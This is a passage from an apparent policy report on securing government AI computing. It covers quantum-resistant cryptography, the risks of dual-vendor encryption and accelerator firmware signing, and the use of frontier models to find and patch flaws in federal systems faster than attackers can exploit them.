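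Classified sites start in a better position, though. Matishak and Martin note that the NSA told operators to find and remove several cryptographic methods, none of which it currently approves for national security systems. A site that follows the current rules should have few of them, except perhaps in older equipment. Otto reports that new equipment for these systems must also be quantum-resistant from 1 January 2027. The government's rules are now more cautious than ordinary commercial practice, since companies use some of the unapproved methods to secure websites and sign software. These stricter rules do not cover the open machines in a national AI programme.

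The findings also cast doubt on one of the SL5 draft's defences, the pair of encryption devices from different suppliers. Two devices with independent 5% risks have a combined risk of 0.25%. If both use the same key agreement method, and there is a 3% chance that the attacker can break it, the total risk rises to about 3.2%, thirteen times as much. Using two suppliers helps only if their devices also rely on different mathematics. An owner could combine a lattice method with a secret key that a courier delivers to both sites, so that an attacker would have to defeat both. Keeping weights off links between distant sites, as the draft requires for its weight enclaves, avoids the problem but limits training to a single site.

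Hardware is harder to fix. Accelerators check a digital signature before they accept new firmware, and the NSA warns that the method for checking it may be difficult or impossible to change after purchase. If someone learned to forge those signatures, a chip would accept malicious firmware as genuine. Replacing 100,000 chips would cost $3.5 billion at Colossus's average hardware cost of $35,000 per chip. There is no public evidence that any accelerator uses a vulnerable method, but a government about to order a machine like Solstice has good reason to ask whether its chips do. Companies have the same problem because they buy the same chips.

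Private companies seem willing to cooperate on this. Eight companies backed the government's call for a faster transition, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which own much of the world's AI computing power (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

### Using the same models for defence

A government can use models like Mythos to find flaws in its own systems before attackers do. The Mythos tests were an early version of this, and the agencies involved presumably learned of flaws to repair. In *After Mythos*, Rosen and Covino propose that CISA and the NSA use AI to run many more test attacks on federal networks. They also want the Energy Department's laboratories to develop AI that protects industrial equipment, such as the controls of power and water systems.

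The value of early access depends on how soon attackers get similar models. Rosen and Covino estimate that China is seven to eight months behind the leading American developers. CSIS reports that most assessments expect China to have models with such hacking abilities in slightly less than a year, if it does not have them already. Defenders may therefore have a lead of several months or none.

Governments also have to repair the flaws they find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model finds 1,000 flaws in an agency's systems and attackers will have an equally good model in 30 weeks. A team that fixes 50 a week will finish in 20 weeks, but one that fixes 20 a week will still have 400 left when attackers get their model. If only 40 of the flaws could lead to anything valuable, the slower team could fix those in two weeks if it could tell which they were. CSIS argues that new models help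 defenders only if trusted access comes with quick prioritisation and repair. The GAO's 567 open recommendations suggest that agencies are weakest at repair.

AI can write the fixes too, but CSIS cites experts who warn that AI-generated code introduces new vulnerabilities more than 10% of the time. At that rate, a thousand fixes could create more than 100 new flaws. That is still a large improvement, as long as somebody checks the fixes. CSIS adds that the best results so far come from pilots and controlled settings, and that almost all the relevant technical experts work in the private sector.

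Isolating a network slows repairs, because staff have to carry each update in by hand and test it before installing it. If a model finds a flaw in commercial software on a classified network, officials may also have to decide how much they can tell the company that has to fix it. Isolation gives them more time because outside attackers cannot easily reach the flaw, but an insider or malware on an infected drive could still exploit it before it is fixed.

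Governments depend on companies for AI models. The experts who wrote to the government in June complained that its restriction on Anthropic's models had deprived defenders of some of their best tools. Rosen and Covino suggest that the Energy Department buy dedicated computing power and negotiate access to leading models, so it can run its own safety and security research in secure buildings. That research would need far fewer chips than training a leading model.

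Even a good testing agreement might not cover a company's most capable models. Rosen and Covino think existing agreements apply only to models a company intends to release, while its most capable ones may stay inside the company for months or for good. Two companies found the weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased models, and the government learned of them because the companies chose to report them.
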